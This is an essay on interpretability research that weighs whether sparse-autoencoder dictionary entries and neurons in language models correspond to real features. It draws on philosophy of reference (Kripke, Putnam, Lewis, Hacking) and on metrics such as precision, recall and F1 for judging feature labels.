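The theory fits much of the evidence on seeds, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries are active less than half as often as stable ones. Surviving a change of size and training text is also better evidence for a feature than a high label score, because there is no obvious reason for a made-up division of the activations to survive. But it doesn't show that the model learned the feature. If f(x) is a sparse sum of atoms aᵢ, then Wf(x) is a sparse sum of atoms Waᵢ for a random matrix W. Unless W maps different atoms to nearly the same direction, a random layer would pass the same tests, even though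 its atoms would come from the text and not from anything the model learned. Running the three tests on a random network would help settle this.

### The case for neurons

Neurons are part of the model's architecture, and the model calculates each one's activation separately, so they don't depend on a second network's random seed. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed unintelligible. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a small model for how well a person could explain them, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14.

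Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

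One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as a normal expansion from one function to related ones. That may well be right, and the neuron is a real unit either way, but "do it yourself" would still be a poor label for what it detects in other words containing "iy".

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output. Whenever a neuron is active, the model adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the activation, to its running state. This addition contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.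 This neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by what it adds. The automated description of its activations doesn't mention John.

The two figures therefore measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles with one main function, while Shone and Dunlap's is the share of sampled occasions on which a neuron added two unrelated concepts together.

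*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, also examines how many neurons matter at once. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons tested in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's workings can be described as sparsely with neurons as with dictionary entries. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also used written descriptions of neurons to compose texts that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive evidence for the descriptions, since a vague one would be little help in writing such a text.

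There is evidence on the other side. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is clear on its own, explaining a single token might involve too many neurons to follow. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the main directions of variation explain the network better than its neurons do. The AlexNet result is weaker evidence against Cammarata, who attributes much of the mess in old image networks to flaws in their design.

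We can thus be much more confident that a neuron exists in the model than that a dictionary entry does. But a random network has neurons too, so their existence doesn't show that they have roles a person can describe. The late-2026 work adds evidence that training gives most neurons such roles.

### The no-miracles argument for features

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers have good reason to treat features as real, and adapt Putnam's no-miracles argument to explain why. They need such an argument because they count an explanation of a model as mechanistic only if the things it mentions exist. For example, the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the ether pushed a bottle into it gives a chain of causes, but it fails their standard if there is no ether.

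Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice, first to a neural network's representations of the world and then to a researcher's explanation of the network. They argue that neural networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen, which would be a miracle if their internal representations didn't correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. So a successful network contains real representations, and there is an ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of them, which they call the ur-explanation. If a researcher's explanation predicts the network's activations layer by layer, and the activations behave as representations should when the researcher intervenes on them, it would be another miracle if that explanation were far from the ur-explanation. They conclude that "we ought to be realists about features" and that the ur-explanation is unique.

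Laudan replied to Putnam that a theory can succeed even if its central terms refer to nothing. Interpretability research now has clearer examples of this than his. Whether "ether" referred to anything is open to dispute, but Korznikov and colleagues chose the 3,200 directions in their artificial data, so they knew that most entries in the three weaker dictionaries matched none of them. Those dictionaries still reproduced most of the variation in the data. Laudan also described the converse case, in which a theory fails although its terms refer. Similarly, a dictionary could lack a real feature, as the dictionary with the other seed lacked the Supreme Court entry, if that entry was real.

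Ayonrinde and Jaburi can fairly answer that their conditions are stricter, since a label that predicts when one entry is active doesn't describe the other layers. As an explanation that meets the conditions, they give an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic, the kind used for hours on a clock. They acknowledge that some other explanations meet them less well. Laudan's reply therefore weakens the everyday inference from a good label to a real feature more than it weakens their argument about whole explanations.

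The claim that a model has only one correct list of features is harder to defend. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B can reproduce its activations about equally well while sharing less than a third of their entries. If reproducing activations well were enough to make a dictionary's entries real, both sets would be real, and neither could be the one correct list.

A realist could respond as Kitcher and Psillos did, by crediting only the parts of a theory that produced its success. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues fit this response, because the entries that recur across seeds also contribute the most. Stanford's complaint that realists pick the successful parts with hindsight has less force here, because researchers can remove an entry and measure the damage today, without waiting for a better theory to show which entries were right. They can also try a label on a random network to measure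 how often it succeeds when there is nothing learned for it to describe, a control that historians of science lack for the ether.

### Steering and Hacking's rule

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that what scientists can do with a thing is better evidence of its existence than what they can predict with it. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he describes physicists searching for free quarks by measuring the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium. They changed the charge by spraying the ball with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positive counterparts. Hacking concluded, "if you can spray them then they are real". In his view, using something as a tool to investigate something else proves that it exists, while merely experimenting on it does not. The rule doesn't require a true theory of electrons, so a long list of false theories doesn't undermine it.

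Steering a model looks similar. A researcher takes the model's state h at some layer and adds a chosen amount c of a feature's direction d:

h′ = h + cd

If d is the coffee direction and the model starts to recommend coffee, the researcher has apparently used the feature to produce an effect.

Chemists also used what they called phlogiston to produce effects. Priestley turned lead calx into lead using a gas he took to be phlogiston, which was actually hydrogen. His success showed that something real was in the vessel, but not that he had described it correctly.

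The problem is worse for directions because they have close neighbours. Suppose that later layers respond to how far the state points along some direction v. Adding c units of another direction d then changes that quantity as much as adding c times the cosine similarity of d and v in units of v. If the similarity is 0.7, the wrong direction has 70% of the effect, and the researcher can make up the rest by increasing c. This may partly explain why Korznikov and colleagues could make targeted changes as well with partly random dictionaries as with fully trained ones.

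Changing a behaviour by steering with a dictionary entry doesn't show that the entry is the one unit behind it, because single neurons and differences between average activations can steer too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a test of controlling which language Llama 3.1 writes in. A direction obtained by subtracting average activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for one built from dictionary entries, although the two used different layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the fixed vectors of single neurons steer about as well as trained methods.

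Steering can even work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that involves an interchange intervention, in which a researcher sets an internal value to the one it would have had on another input. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let a be a quantity that is 1 when a text is about coffee and −1 when it is about tea, but which nothing later in the model reads. Let b be a quantity that strongly affects the output but is always 0 in practice. Now take the direction halfway between them, so that a state's value along it is (a + b)/√2. This is 1/√2 for the coffee text and −1/√2 for the tea text. Giving the tea text the coffee text's value along this direction adds 1 to both a and b:

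(a, b) = (−1, 0) → (0, 1)

The output changes because b is no longer 0. The direction predicts the topic and can be used to control the output, but the unaltered model never used it to compute its output from the topic.

Electrons pass Hacking's test more convincingly because the physicists relied on a specific property, the electron's charge, and could calculate what effect each spraying should have. A comparable test of the coffee direction would push the model equally hard along neighbouring directions and see whether the effect is strongest along the labelled one. It would also check that the model reaches the altered state by itself on ordinary text, which is not true of (0, 1). Making Llama choose coffee over a margarita is good evidence that some direction near the labelled one is related to coffee, but these further comparisons are needed to show that the dictionary entry is that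 direction.

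## The causal test: what produced the feature

A feature that is a real unit of the model could still be about coffee, a spelling, or nothing outside the model. Under the causal criterion, what the feature is about depends on its history. This criterion comes from a theory of names that the philosopher Saul Kripke presented in lectures in 1970 and later published as *Naming and Necessity*.

### How a name keeps its bearer

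Before Kripke, most philosophers thought a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Kripke pointed out that speakers often have no description that fits only one person, or have one that fits the wrong person. Some people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is true of many others, yet they can still talk about him. Most people who have heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano believe he discovered the standard axioms of arithmetic. But as Soames explains in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*, Peano credited them to Richard Dedekind. If the description fixed the reference, these people would be talking about Dedekind when they said "Peano".

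Kripke's alternative has two stages:

1. Somebody introduces the name, by pointing to its bearer or by describing the bearer. Parents name a baby, for example.
2. Other people pick up the name and pass it on. Each new user intends to refer to whatever the previous user referred to.

Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to Feynman without being able to describe him or remember where they heard the name. The intention matters because people can also reuse a name for something else. In Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark.

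Reference can also change by accident. In the usual account, local people used "Madagascar" for part of the African mainland, and newcomers who picked up the name mistakenly applied it to the island, whose name it now is. Soames concludes that the causal chain matters a great deal, but that what speakers are trying to talk about matters too.

Putnam extended the theory to natural kinds, such as water, gold and tigers. Someone introduces a word while in contact with a sample, and the word then applies to anything of the same kind, whatever that kind turns out to be. This is why "water" in 1750 did not apply to the lookalike liquid on Putnam's distant planet. For things nobody can point to, Putnam suggested that scientists often use a causal description, such as "the magnitude responsible for these effects". Hoefer and Martí write in *Realism, Reference & Perspective* that Benjamin Franklin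 might have introduced "electricity" this way, by pointing to lightning and the sparks from his kite and naming whatever caused them.

### Why "electron" survived

The theory explains how scientists can change their beliefs about a thing and still refer to it. In 1906 J. J. Thomson and his colleagues thought electrons were particles with constant mass and constant negative charge, as physicists still do. But Hoefer and Martí think Thomson's group would also have said that an electron always has a definite position and has no wave-like nature. By the 1970s physicists rejected both claims. If "electron" had meant whatever fitted all of Thomson's beliefs, it would have referred to nothing. On the causal account, he was talking about the same particles as later physicists and was wrong about some of their properties. Likewise, Dalton thought atoms were indivisible, but physicists who later split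 them did not conclude that his atoms had never existed.

Palaeontologists made even larger errors about *Megalosaurus*, but the name still refers to the animal that left the bones. Early researchers described it as an amphibious animal that walked on four legs and grew up to 22 metres long. It actually lived on land, walked on its hind legs and grew to about 6 metres.

By this standard, a feature could be about coffee even if the model represents coffee badly. The Llama feature that doesn't respond to "ristretto" would just fail to detect one kind of coffee.

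### Does every old term refer to something?

In 1982, Hardin and Rosenberg suggested that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. Their suggestion relies on a causal criterion, since the field causes the phenomena that the ether was meant to explain. By the same criterion, "caloric" would refer to the energy of moving molecules and "phlogiston" to oxygen, which takes part in burning.

*Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey, 1992) objects that Michael Devitt's account of reference makes it too easy for a term to refer. On that account, a theoretical term refers to the aspects of reality that prompted its use. Since something always prompts the use of a term, no term could fail to refer, and the realist's claim that the terms of mature science usually refer would be trivial. Devitt suggested limiting the account to "appropriate" aspects of reality, but Cummiskey replies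 that this is uninformative until someone explains which aspects are appropriate.

If "phlogiston" referred to oxygen, "dephlogisticated air" would mean air without its oxygen, although the gas in Priestley's vessel was oxygen. Stahl's claim that a metal loses phlogiston when it turns to calx would mean that the metal loses oxygen, when it actually gains oxygen. A causal theorist can allow for large errors, but it is hard to believe that chemists who gave up phlogiston for oxygen were rejecting and accepting the same thing.

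Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, replies that this objection misrepresents Kripke's theory. In that theory, the causal chain connects earlier users of a name with later ones. Kripke never held that a name refers to whatever caused people to introduce it. He also allowed that some names refer by description, such as "Jack the Ripper", which names whoever committed certain murders. If a different person had committed each murder, there would have been no Jack the Ripper. Raatikainen suggests that "phlogiston" similarly meant something like "the substance emitted in combustion", and since there is no such substance, it referred to nothing.

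This is a good defence of Kripke, but it doesn't help Hardin and Rosenberg, since nobody introduced "ether" by pointing to a sample either. It also relies heavily on descriptions to fix the reference when scientists name something they can't observe. The causal chain then explains only how later speakers inherit that reference.

A phrase like "the deception feature" could fail to refer to anything if several directions together produce the effects we attribute to one. The name "Jack the Ripper" might have failed in the same way if several people had committed the murders attributed to one killer.

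Hoefer and Martí's reply relies less on descriptions. They regard naming as a process in which scientists gradually find "epistemic handles", or ways to detect, produce or measure the thing they have named. Once scientists agree on enough of these handles, the term has an established reference, even if the original description was wrong. For example, physicists proposed the neutrino to account for energy that seemed to go missing in a type of radioactive decay. For decades they thought it had no mass, but when they found in 1998 that it did, they didn't conclude that neutrinos don't exist. The apparent handles on phlogiston, by contrast, did not hold up as experiments improved.

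This fits the old cases better than just looking for a cause. Priestley's conversion of lead calx into lead was a handle on hydrogen, though it must have looked like a handle on phlogiston. Michelson and Morley tried to get a new handle on the ether and failed. However, Hoefer and Martí don't say how many handles are enough, and they accept that a term's reference can be indeterminate for a time. They imagine a history in which chemists decide that burning absorbs phlogiston, keep the word, and come to use it for oxygen.

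### One sample, many kinds

Someone who introduces the word "tiger" by pointing to an animal may also be pointing to a Siberian tiger, and is certainly pointing to a feline and a mammal, so the pointing alone doesn't settle which kind the word covers. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the word could apply to the animal as a tiger or as a mammal. Raatikainen notes that Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who defend a causal theory, concede that the namer must have some general category in mind, such as "animal". Their account therefore involves a little description as well as causes, although people who learn the word later don't need to know the category.

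A similar problem arises along the chain of causes. The tiger's parents produced the tiger, light reflected from the tiger forms an image on the namer's retina, and that image causes activity in the brain. All of these help cause the namer to use the word, but the word refers only to the tiger. Several causes can also act together. In the tubes Thomson's generation used to study electrons, negatively charged ions travelled alongside the electrons.

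People can partly solve these problems by intending to name the animal and not its image. It is much less clear what could take the place of that intention for a feature. The coffee feature responds to numbers computed from tokens. Those tokens came from text that somebody wrote, perhaps drawing on their experience of coffee. A causal criterion has to determine which of these causes the feature refers to.

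### Two kinds of cause

A feature's causes include the training examples that shaped it and the inputs that activate it now. For a neuron, the effect of training can be written down. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the results, and many networks replace a negative total with zero. Let the vector x be the neuron's inputs on one training example, and w its weights. In the simplest form of training, each example adds cx to the weights, where c is a number that depends on whether more or less activation would have reduced the model's error. After many examples,

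w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + …

where w₀ is the random starting point. If the neuron's output on an example is zero because the total was negative, c is zero too, and the example leaves the weights alone. Large models' training methods rescale these changes, but the weights still come from many small contributions.

This suggests that a neuron refers to what the examples that shaped it have in common. But some values of c are negative. For example, text about coffins might have shaped a coffee neuron by making it less active on coffins, and that wouldn't make the neuron about coffins.

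A dictionary entry depends on both the language model's training on one collection of text and the sparse autoencoder's training on the model's activations on another. If two autoencoders produce different entries for the same model, the difference comes from the autoencoders' training and is not evidence about what the model learned to represent.

What shaped a feature during training and what activates it now can suggest different referents. When Llama's coffee feature activates on "coffin", the word "coffin" causes the activation, although most of the text that shaped the feature was presumably about coffee. When a researcher steers the model by adding the coffee direction to its state, the researcher causes the activation, but nobody would say that the feature refers to the researcher.

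In an extreme version of Putnam's thought experiment, the inhabitants of a distant planet happen to write exactly the same text as people on Earth, but use "water" for a different liquid. A model trained on their text could have exactly the same weights as one trained on ours. If someone brought that model to Earth, its water feature would refer to the alien liquid if reference depends on training, but to water if reference depends on what activates the feature now.

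A feature's present causes are a poor criterion on their own for what it refers to. If a feature referred to whatever activated it, it could never misrepresent anything, which is the simplest form of the disjunction problem. A criterion based on training at least allows for error, because a feature can later respond to something that had no part in shaping it.

### Anchoring without intentions

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) develop a version of Kripke's theory based on training. They imagine a neural network called SmartCredit, which classifies a mortgage applicant, Lucie, as "high risk", and ask what makes its output mean that. In their view, looking for the answer inside the network is like studying a banknote's molecules to find out why it is valuable.

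Kripke's theory doesn't apply to SmartCredit as it stands, because the program has never pointed to anything and doesn't intend to use words as other speakers do. Cappelen and Dever regard pointing and intending as details of how humans manage to refer. Their method, which they call anthropocentric abstraction, is to look for a more general pattern that both people and programs can fit. In Kripke's story, the first naming anchors a word to a thing. The nearest equivalent for SmartCredit is its training, in which people labelled past cases "high risk" or "low risk" and a scoring rule favoured outputs that matched. Cappelen and Dever propose that this process anchors the "high risk" output to the property of being high risk, without the program needing any intentions of its own.

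The intentions of the people who labelled the cases may matter. Suppose a programmer, Pat, mistakenly labels three people as high risk. The model's "high risk" output could then refer to the property Pat meant to mark, or to whatever the cases labelled high risk actually share. Only the second option doesn't depend on human intentions at all, but its result is awkward. Because three of the cases aren't high risk, what they all share is something like "being high risk or being one of these three people".

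The scoring rule may matter too. Let L be the probability that the program gives to "high risk", and let A be 1 if the label is "high risk" and 0 if it isn't. Two common penalties are

Brier score: (L − A)²

log loss: −log L if A = 1, or −log(1 − L) if A = 0

Suppose the program gives a high-risk applicant a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01. The Brier penalty rises by less than 2%, but the log loss rises by 50%, so training with log loss does more to discourage confident mistakes. Cappelen and Dever imagine that the program is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators, and suggest that its output might then mean "high risk" under one rule and "bitcoin speculator, or otherwise high risk" under the other. They choose between such interpretations by asking which would give the program's users more knowledge. The answer can depend on how many bitcoin speculators apply for loans and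 on the bank's policy towards them. This is surprising for a theory that began with history, since a change in the bank's policy can't change how the program learned.

Their account is mainly about outputs, and they leave internal states for later work. The account fits a probe well, because researchers label examples for the probe and score its answers, but a probe is the researchers' instrument, not part of the model. Nobody labels examples for the coffee feature. A language model's basic training scores only its next-token predictions, and a sparse autoencoder's training uses no labels.

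All of a model's features come from the same training run, so the run as a whole can't explain why one is about coffee and another about tea. A researcher has to find out which parts of the training shaped each feature, and that requires looking inside the model. Cappelen and Dever also hold that content can't be found by looking at a system's internal structure, but for features this is only partly right.

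Training can also continue after a feature has formed. Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories once it is in use. It might become better at detecting cancer, find a category that makes more medical sense, or drift into tracking something useless. They admit that a simple version of Kripke's theory doesn't settle whether the detector's output would still be about cancer in each case. The same question arises whenever developers fine-tune a language model by training it further for a particular purpose.

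### Can text connect a model to coffee?

A model trained only on text has never encountered coffee, which might seem to rule out a causal connection to it. Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry in 1990 about older AI systems that manipulated symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can get from one string of characters to another, but never to the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same worry about language models, which compute with vectors. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the relevant one is referential grounding, which connects a representation to something in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

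*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes arguments by Mandelkern and Linzen and by Koch that people have already used the text a model learns from to refer to things. A model could then inherit the reference of "Napoleon" much as a person does from a history book. This may well work for the words a model writes, but it doesn't work directly for features, because a coffee feature forms during training and nobody passes it on to the model.

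In a 2026 post marking the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière set out two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, though the causal route can be long and indirect. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

They think text can satisfy the first condition because people who live in the world write it, and we also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly. For the second, they rely mainly on fine-tuning. Training a model to give accurate answers favours internal states that help it get the facts right, and what counts as right depends on the world. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the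 positions on the board, because this helps it predict the next move.

They argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that receives images might still represent only patterns of pixels. But in their update, they add that some newer robot models learn from images, language and movements together, so training can select internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

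If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a feature can be about coffee even if the model has had no direct contact with it. But this doesn't show that any particular feature is about coffee. A feature for the letters "coff" also has causes in the training text and could help the model predict the next token. They also take seriously the possibility that a model's representations don't line up with human concepts at all.

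### Wolves in the snow

An invented example shows how far causes can determine what a feature refers to. A developer trains a program to tell wolves from dogs, but all the wolf photographs happen to show snow and all the dog photographs show grass. One neuron has two inputs. The first, s, measures the amount of snow, and the second, a, measures how wolf-like the animal's shape is. Snow fills most of each wolf photograph, so let s = 3 and a = 1 for those, and let both be 0 for the dog photographs.

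If the weights start very close to zero, the training formula gives the result. Each wolf photograph adds a multiple of (3, 1) to the weights, and the dog photographs add nothing. The weights therefore end up close to (3C, C) for some number C, and the neuron's activation is 3Cs + Ca:

| Photograph | Snow (s) | Wolf shape (a) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 3 | 1 | 10C |
| Dog on grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
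| Dog in snow | 3 | 0 | 9C |
| Wolf on grass | 0 | 1 | C |

If the program answers "wolf" whenever the activation is above 5C, it labels every training photograph correctly. But it labels a dog in snow as a wolf, and misses a wolf on grass.

If what the neuron is about depends on the developer's intention in labelling the photographs, it is about wolves and misrepresents the dog in snow. If it depends on what the photographs share, the qua problem returns, because they all show wolves, snow and wolves in snow. Snow contributed most to the weights, which suggests that the neuron is about snow. But the snow is in the training set only because somebody photographed wolves there, so the wolves come earlier in the same chain of causes. Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition doesn't decide between wolves and snow either, because training favoured the neuron for helping the program match the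 label "wolf", which it did mainly by responding to snow.

The training history rules out some candidates. Even if the neuron also activates on white sand, it isn't specifically about sand, because no picture of sand helped shape it, though it might be about white ground in general. But more photographs of wolves in snow can't determine which of the remaining candidates the neuron is about. Photographs of wolves on grass would show how the neuron responds now, but training on them would change the neuron rather than reveal what it had been about.

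## The descriptive test: what fits the label

In the wolf example, the neuron's history didn't determine whether the neuron referred to wolves, snow or wolves in snow. Under the descriptive criterion, a researcher sets history aside, writes down a candidate description, such as "wolves", and checks how well it fits what the neuron responds to.

The descriptive test comes from descriptivism, the theory of names that Kripke attacked. On this theory, a term refers to whatever uniquely fits the description speakers attach to it. "The first person to walk on the moon" refers to Neil Armstrong because only he fits the description. If nothing fits, or several things fit equally well, the term refers to nothing.

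### Defining a term by its place in a theory

Scientists often introduce new terms in groups and explain each one using the others, as physicists do with "force" and "mass". This looks circular. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), the American philosopher David Lewis avoided the circle by defining all the new terms at once:

1. Write the whole theory as one long sentence, T(t₁, t₂, …), in which t₁, t₂ and so on are the new terms and people already understand all the other words.
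2. Replace the new terms with variables, which gives T(x₁, x₂, …).
3. Look for things that make the sentence true when they take the place of the variables. If exactly one set of things does so, the new terms refer to them.

Lewis later compared this to a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, and describes what each did. The guests have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they can follow the story. If exactly three people did those things, the letters refer to them.

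A short version of the sentence for Stahl's theory would be:

*There is exactly one x such that everything that burns contains x, burning releases x, and every metal is a calx combined with x.*

No single substance escapes from everything that burns, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing. "Ether" also refers to nothing if its description includes a material medium with a state of rest, and so does "caloric" if its description includes a fluid that nobody can create or destroy. Most people would agree. But "dephlogisticated air" fails the test too, because its description mentions phlogiston, yet Priestley seems to have been talking about something when he told his friends about the gas in his vessel.

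### Too hard to refer

The usual objection is that descriptivism makes it too hard for a term to refer to anything. Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. If that is part of the description, nothing fits it, and his chemistry was about nothing. The problem is worse for theories that make more claims. If a theory makes twenty independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

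Lewis's answer was that a term can refer to whatever comes closest to fitting the theory, provided that it comes close enough and has no equally good rival. This allows "atom" to refer, but it requires a rule for how close is close enough. Everything that burns contains electrons, and metals lose them when they turn to calx, so a rule lenient enough to let Dalton's "atom" refer to atoms might also let "phlogiston" refer to electrons.

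A descriptivist can reply that some claims matter more to a theory than others. The claim that burning releases phlogiston was central to phlogiston theory, whereas Dalton could have given up the claim that atoms are indivisible and kept most of his chemistry. This is a reasonable reading of the two theories, but central claims are much easier to tell from minor ones after we learn which claims were true.

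### Scoring a label

Automated labelling is descriptivism in practice. If a description predicts a feature's activations on new text well enough, researchers take the feature to be about whatever the description picks out.

Unlike a theoretical term, a feature has its role in the model before anyone describes it. Stahl's followers relied on a description to use the theoretical term "phlogiston". If attaching the label "coffee" were enough to make a feature refer to coffee, no label could be wrong. The description has to fit the activations, so Lamsiyah and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves.

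Labellers face Lewis's problem of how many exceptions to allow. To count exceptions, a researcher needs a collection of test cases and a record of which ones fall under the concept. Let TP be the number of cases that fall under the concept and activate the feature, FP the number that activate it without falling under the concept, and FN the number that fall under the concept without activating it. Then

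precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the label. Recall is the share of the label's cases that activate the feature. A coffee feature has lower precision if it activates on "coffin" and lower recall if it doesn't activate on "ristretto".

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows what each measure misses, using a hypothetical neuron that activates on the three pets among six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall" because it measures how well the label predicts the neuron, but the table uses the definitions above. The last column is F1, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

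| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the label "animal" is too broad but would score as well as "pet" on precision, and "dog" is too narrow but would score as well as "pet" on recall. A very common check is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only precision, so "animal" would pass.

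Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scoring methods by altering correct labels. They made the labels too narrow, for example by deleting half of the cases marked as belonging to the concept, or too broad, by adding extra cases. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five methods passed, including F1. One failed method, a shortcut that Bricken and colleagues used, calculates a correlation from a mixture of the strongest examples and random ones.

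Even F1 depends on the choice of test cases. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) searched 36 dictionaries of features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, for entries that matched the first letters of words. For each letter, they took the most selective entry that activated on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. At least 70% of the tokens that activated the entry started with that letter in only 5% of cases. More often, the entry activated on nearly all of the letter's tokens and many others. The entry for "b" also activated on "getBean" and "listBox", so "has the letter near the start" would be a closer description.

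A language model's description for "b" had an F1 of 0.93 on a held-out sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group instead of matching the groups' true proportions, so being too broad barely lowered a description's score.

### Changing one thing in a picture

A concept may not be the best label for the feature that matches it best. If a network's only relevant neuron responds to pets, that neuron is the best available match for "dog", but "dog" is still a poor label for it. Automated labelling starts with a feature and looks for a concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead started with concepts that people had already marked in photographs.

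They used bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as leg colour, and photographs of everyday scenes annotated for 80 kinds of object. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute or object, they found the entry with the highest F1, or a group of up to three entries that counted as active if any of them was.

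An entry with a high F1 might only be responding to something that usually accompanies the attribute. If most birds with spotted breasts are thrushes, for example, an entry for thrushes would fit the label "spotted breast" quite well. To separate an attribute from what accompanies it, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird and leave everything else alone. After checking the results, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which the generator had removed one kind of object from one scene.

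If the generator turns a plain breast into a spotted one, the entry matched to "spotted" should switch on and the entry matched to "plain" should switch off. For each pair, a change is 1 if the entry switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The score is

average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

so a perfect dictionary would score 2 on the birds, and one that ignored the edits would score 0. Untrained dictionaries scored close to 0.

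On the birds, dictionaries with better matches generally did better on the edited pairs too, except for those that keep a fixed number of the strongest entries for each picture. Their matches improved as the dictionaries grew to 2,048 entries, but their score on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four types of dictionary did worse on the edited pairs once they grew beyond a moderate size, even though their matches stayed as good or improved. Klotz and colleagues had already corrected for the greater chance of a lucky match in a larger dictionary by subtracting what an untrained dictionary of the same size would score. Some entries in the large dictionaries probably tracked things that accompany the attributes, as in the thrush example.

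The edits are imperfect, and the researchers estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs they didn't review by hand are faulty. Still, the edits are a much harder test for a label than new photographs of the same kind, because they include combinations that ordinary photographs rarely show.

Labels can also fail on things missing from a dictionary's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained dictionaries on photographs from nine classes and left out a tenth, the tench, a freshwater fish. They then searched for combinations of entries that picked out tench. In one type of dictionary, the best combination had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of 0.61. Almost everything it flagged was a tench, so someone who looked only at its activations would label it "tench", although it missed about four tench in ten. This was an easy case because only the dictionary lacked tench, and the underlying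 image model already separated them from the other classes almost perfectly.

### What activates a feature and what it does

The descriptions so far have covered what activates a feature. A researcher can also describe how the feature affects the model's output, and the two descriptions may differ. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Increasing the feature made the model write more about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

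The researchers tested descriptions of both types in two ways. In the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more, on average, than the other five. In the output test, the researchers increased the feature's activation while the model wrote, then did the same with two random features. They asked another language model which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

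Descriptions based on activating examples passed the input test for 85.6% of a sample of neurons in Llama 3.1, compared with 71.2% and 74% for descriptions from two methods based on outputs. The output-based methods did better on the output test for dictionary entries from Gemma 2, passing for 56.5% and 54.9% of entries, compared with 49.2% for the example-based descriptions. Descriptions that combined both types of evidence generally did best on both tests.

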